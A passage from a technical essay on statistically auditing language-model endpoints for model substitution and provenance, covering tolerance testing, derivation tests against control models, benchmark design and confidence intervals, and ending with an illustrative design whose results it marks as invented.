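Tolerance can be expensive. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes a test for the total absolute difference in probability between a known distribution and a sampled one. It is meant to accept below a third of a chosen distance ε and reject above ε, with error rate δ. The number of samples grows in proportion to:

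$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{k}{\log k}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

Here k is the number of possible texts up to a certain length, and the second term gives the extra samples needed for tolerance. For a million possible texts, √k is 1,000 but k/log k is about 72,000. There are far too many possible 50-token answers to test this way, so an auditor has to define the margin on a simpler summary, such as the Hamming MMD or the frequencies of tool choices.

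To choose the margin θ, the auditor can run the claimed model on several hosts, at several precisions and under several system prompts, then set θ above nearly all the resulting distances. The auditor has to decide which changes count as honest. Eight-bit weights are a borderline case. Wang and colleagues found that MET, RUT and AgentProv all accepted 8-bit copies of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B, and all rejected a 4-bit copy of the Llama model. An auditor could therefore allow 8-bit weights but not 4-bit weights, at least for the Llama model.

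Checking the false-positive rate takes more honest deployments than most studies have used. If a method produces no false positives on 15 independent honest deployments, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% at the same confidence takes 59 such deployments with no false positives.

### Calibrating derivation against unrelated models

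*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests whether one model was derived from another, using unrelated models to measure how much agreement to expect by chance. Zero distance isn't a useful baseline for such tests, because fine-tuning changes a model and unrelated models also agree on many things.

Their test needs only text. The auditor sends the suspect thousands of unfinished sentences, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", and records the most likely next token. The auditor sends the same sentences to the suspected parent and to a set of control models, which are models that the suspect can't descend from. The similarity of two models is the share of sentences for which they give the same token:

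$$\mu=\frac{\text{number of sentences with the same next token}}{\text{number of sentences}}$$

A z-test (a standard test for the difference between two proportions) then checks whether the suspect agrees more with the suspected parent than with each control. Suppose it agrees with the suspected parent on 50% of 3,000 sentences and with the closest control on 46%. The difference is 3.1 standard errors, so p is about 0.001. With 300 sentences, the same percentages would give p = 0.16.

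The test reports descent only if the suspected parent beats every control. It also applies the Holm correction, which makes the thresholds stricter when there are several tests. The correction isn't necessary for a single suspected parent, because requiring it to beat every control already keeps the statistical error below 5%.

Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on two collections of models from Hugging Face. One has 100 models derived from ten pretrained models with 1 to 4 billion weights. The other has 383 derived models and 57 pretrained ones, all with under a billion weights, plus others with no known parent. The auditor didn't name a suspected parent, so the method had to search for it among all the pretrained models. Precision is the share of the method's positive results that were correct, and recall is the share of derived models whose parent it found.

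| Sentences | Larger models: precision | Recall | Smaller models: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 sentences, precision was between 90% and 95%, and recall was 89% for the larger models and 82% for the smaller ones. Recall was close to the highest the method could achieve, since the true parent was the most similar model in only 93% and 89% of cases, respectively.

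Precision fell as the number of sentences rose. Equality tests have the same problem with large samples. With 30,000 sentences, a lead of one percentage point would be statistically significant, but models can differ by that much for reasons unrelated to descent, such as similar training data. Requiring a minimum lead, chosen in advance, might fix this, but Nikolić and colleagues don't test it.

The choice of controls matters even more. With four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which include specialised medical and coding models. A coding model will resemble any other coding model more than it resembles four general-purpose models. The controls should therefore include models built for the same purpose as the suspected parent.

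When the auditor named a suspected parent, precision was close to 100%. But the wrong parents in that experiment were chosen at random, and a real dispute is more likely to involve a close relative.

An auditor can use fewer sentences by choosing ones on which the reference models disagree. In the experiment, this cut the number needed from 3,000 to 500 with about the same accuracy, but the guarantee on the error rate no longer holds because the sentences are not a random sample. All the models were small by current standards, and nobody was trying to hide a model's origin.

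### Relatives, baselines and blind labels

A derivation benchmark should include siblings and grandparents among the wrong candidates, because telling families apart is too easy. Using changes in probability measured on 25 random questions, BReF separated parents from models of other families with an average AUC of 0.982, but it identified only about 18 of the 22 parents.

Simple baselines are also more informative when the models being compared are close relatives. When Zeng and colleagues compared parents with other members of the same family, BReF had an AUC of 0.897 and counting matching answers had 0.713, so BReF's extra information was clearly useful. But 25 random questions also gave an average AUC of 0.897, so BReF's way of choosing questions added nothing on this measure.

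The team should choose all settings on one set of model families and report results on another. It should also tune rival methods as much as the new one.

Someone outside the team should give the endpoints code names and keep the key secret until the team has submitted its verdicts. Otherwise the team may be tempted to rerun a test that gives a surprising result, or to drop malformed replies only when they hurt its results.

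The labels should come from documents rather than the models' behaviour. Zeng and colleagues checked their 22 parents against public records and found strong evidence, such as structured metadata, for 15. Nikolić and colleagues had to infer some labels from model names or similar weights. Labels based on similar weights could make the benchmark easier, because they favour descendants that have changed little. The team should also record the exact version of every model, which Zeng and colleagues did not do.

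### Counting independent cases

BReF found 22 of 22 parents, but a perfect score on 22 cases doesn't mean that the method is always right. If its true success rate were p, it would get all n cases right with probability pⁿ. The lower end of an exact 95% interval is the rate at which this probability is 2.5%:

$$p^{22}=0.025\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx0.846$$

The interval runs from about 85% to 100%. This assumes that the cases are independent, but the 22 models come from only six families. If we count families instead, BReF got everything right in all six, and the interval for the share of families where it does so runs from 54% to 100%.

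Zeng and colleagues also calculated intervals by bootstrap. They resampled the suspects 10,000 times, keeping each suspect's comparisons together, and then repeated this with whole families. This is the right approach to related data, but it fails for a perfect score. Their interval for BReF's AUC against other families runs from 1.0000 to 1.0000, because every resample of perfectly separated data is also perfectly separated. That interval does not show how BReF would do on new models. The bootstrap is more informative for scores below the maximum. BReF's AUC against all non-parents was 0.983, and resampling families gave an interval from 0.971 to 0.996. Six families are too few to trust that interval fully.

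A fair comparison runs both methods on the same endpoints and analyses the results as pairs. Suppose one method is right on 80 of 100 endpoints and another on 88. A test that treats the scores as separate samples gives p = 0.12. McNemar's test, which Zeng and colleagues used to compare BReF with its rivals, uses only the endpoints where one method is right and the other wrong. If the second method was right everywhere the first was, and on eight more endpoints, all eight disagreements favour it. The chance of such a one-sided split between equal methods is 2/2⁸, or 0.008. If the methods instead disagreed on 28 endpoints and split them 18 to 10, p is 0.19. The totals are the same in both cases, so a paper should also publish the result for each endpoint.

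Nikolić and colleagues give every model the same sentences, but their z-test ignores this pairing. If easy sentences produce agreement with both the parent and the controls, a paired test would probably need fewer sentences.

McNemar's test still treats related endpoints as independent. A stricter version adds up each method's score within a family, then swaps the two methods' scores in every possible combination of families. With six families there are 64 combinations, so even if one method wins in every family, p can't be lower than 2/64 (0.031). With five families, the result can't be significant at 0.05.

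### An illustrative design

Here is how these steps could fit together. The design is an illustration, and its results are invented.

Each method tests whether an endpoint serves the claimed model at 8-bit precision or better. The provider may add a system prompt. The organisers pick 24 open models from different makers, 12 for choosing settings and 12 for the final test. For each model they build five honest endpoints and five dishonest ones, which makes 120 endpoints in the final test. Each method's threshold is set so that it flags three of the 60 honest endpoints built from the 12 models used for choosing settings.

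Every method may use up to 30,000 tokens per suspect, counting input and output. If a Wikipedia prompt takes 60 tokens, MET can keep its usual 250 answers. ZeroPrint would have to collect about five answers per prompt instead of 20, or shorten its answers. If the tool descriptions take 300 tokens and a call takes 40, AgentProv can make only 88 requests. The organisers repeat the comparison with limits of 7,500 and 120,000 tokens to see whether the ranking changes.

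The final test at 30,000 tokens might produce this table, where each entry is the number of endpoints flagged out of 12:

| Endpoint | Should it be flagged? | Method A | Method B | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another type of GPU | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Different serving software | No | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8-bit copy | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Short system prompt | No | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Long system prompt | No | 1 | 4 | 1 |
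| 4-bit copy | Yes | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Older version from the same maker | Yes | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| Smaller model from the same family | Yes | 11 | 12 | 8 |
| Another maker's model | Yes | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Smaller model on 30% of requests | Yes | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Method B detects 47 of the 60 dishonest endpoints, Method A detects 37 and the baseline detects 26. Suppose B detects more than A in eight families, fewer in one and the same number in three. A sign test that counts each family once gives p = 0.04, so B probably has more power than A.

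A and B have similar overall false-positive rates, at 5% and 7%, but all four of B's false alarms come from endpoints with long system prompts. B flags four of the 12 honest endpoints with such prompts (33%, with an exact 95% interval from 10% to 65%), while A flags one. This difference could easily be chance (p is at least 0.25), so an auditor should test B on more honest endpoints with long prompts before using it on providers that add them.

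The row for another maker's model can't rank the methods, because even the baseline detects every case.
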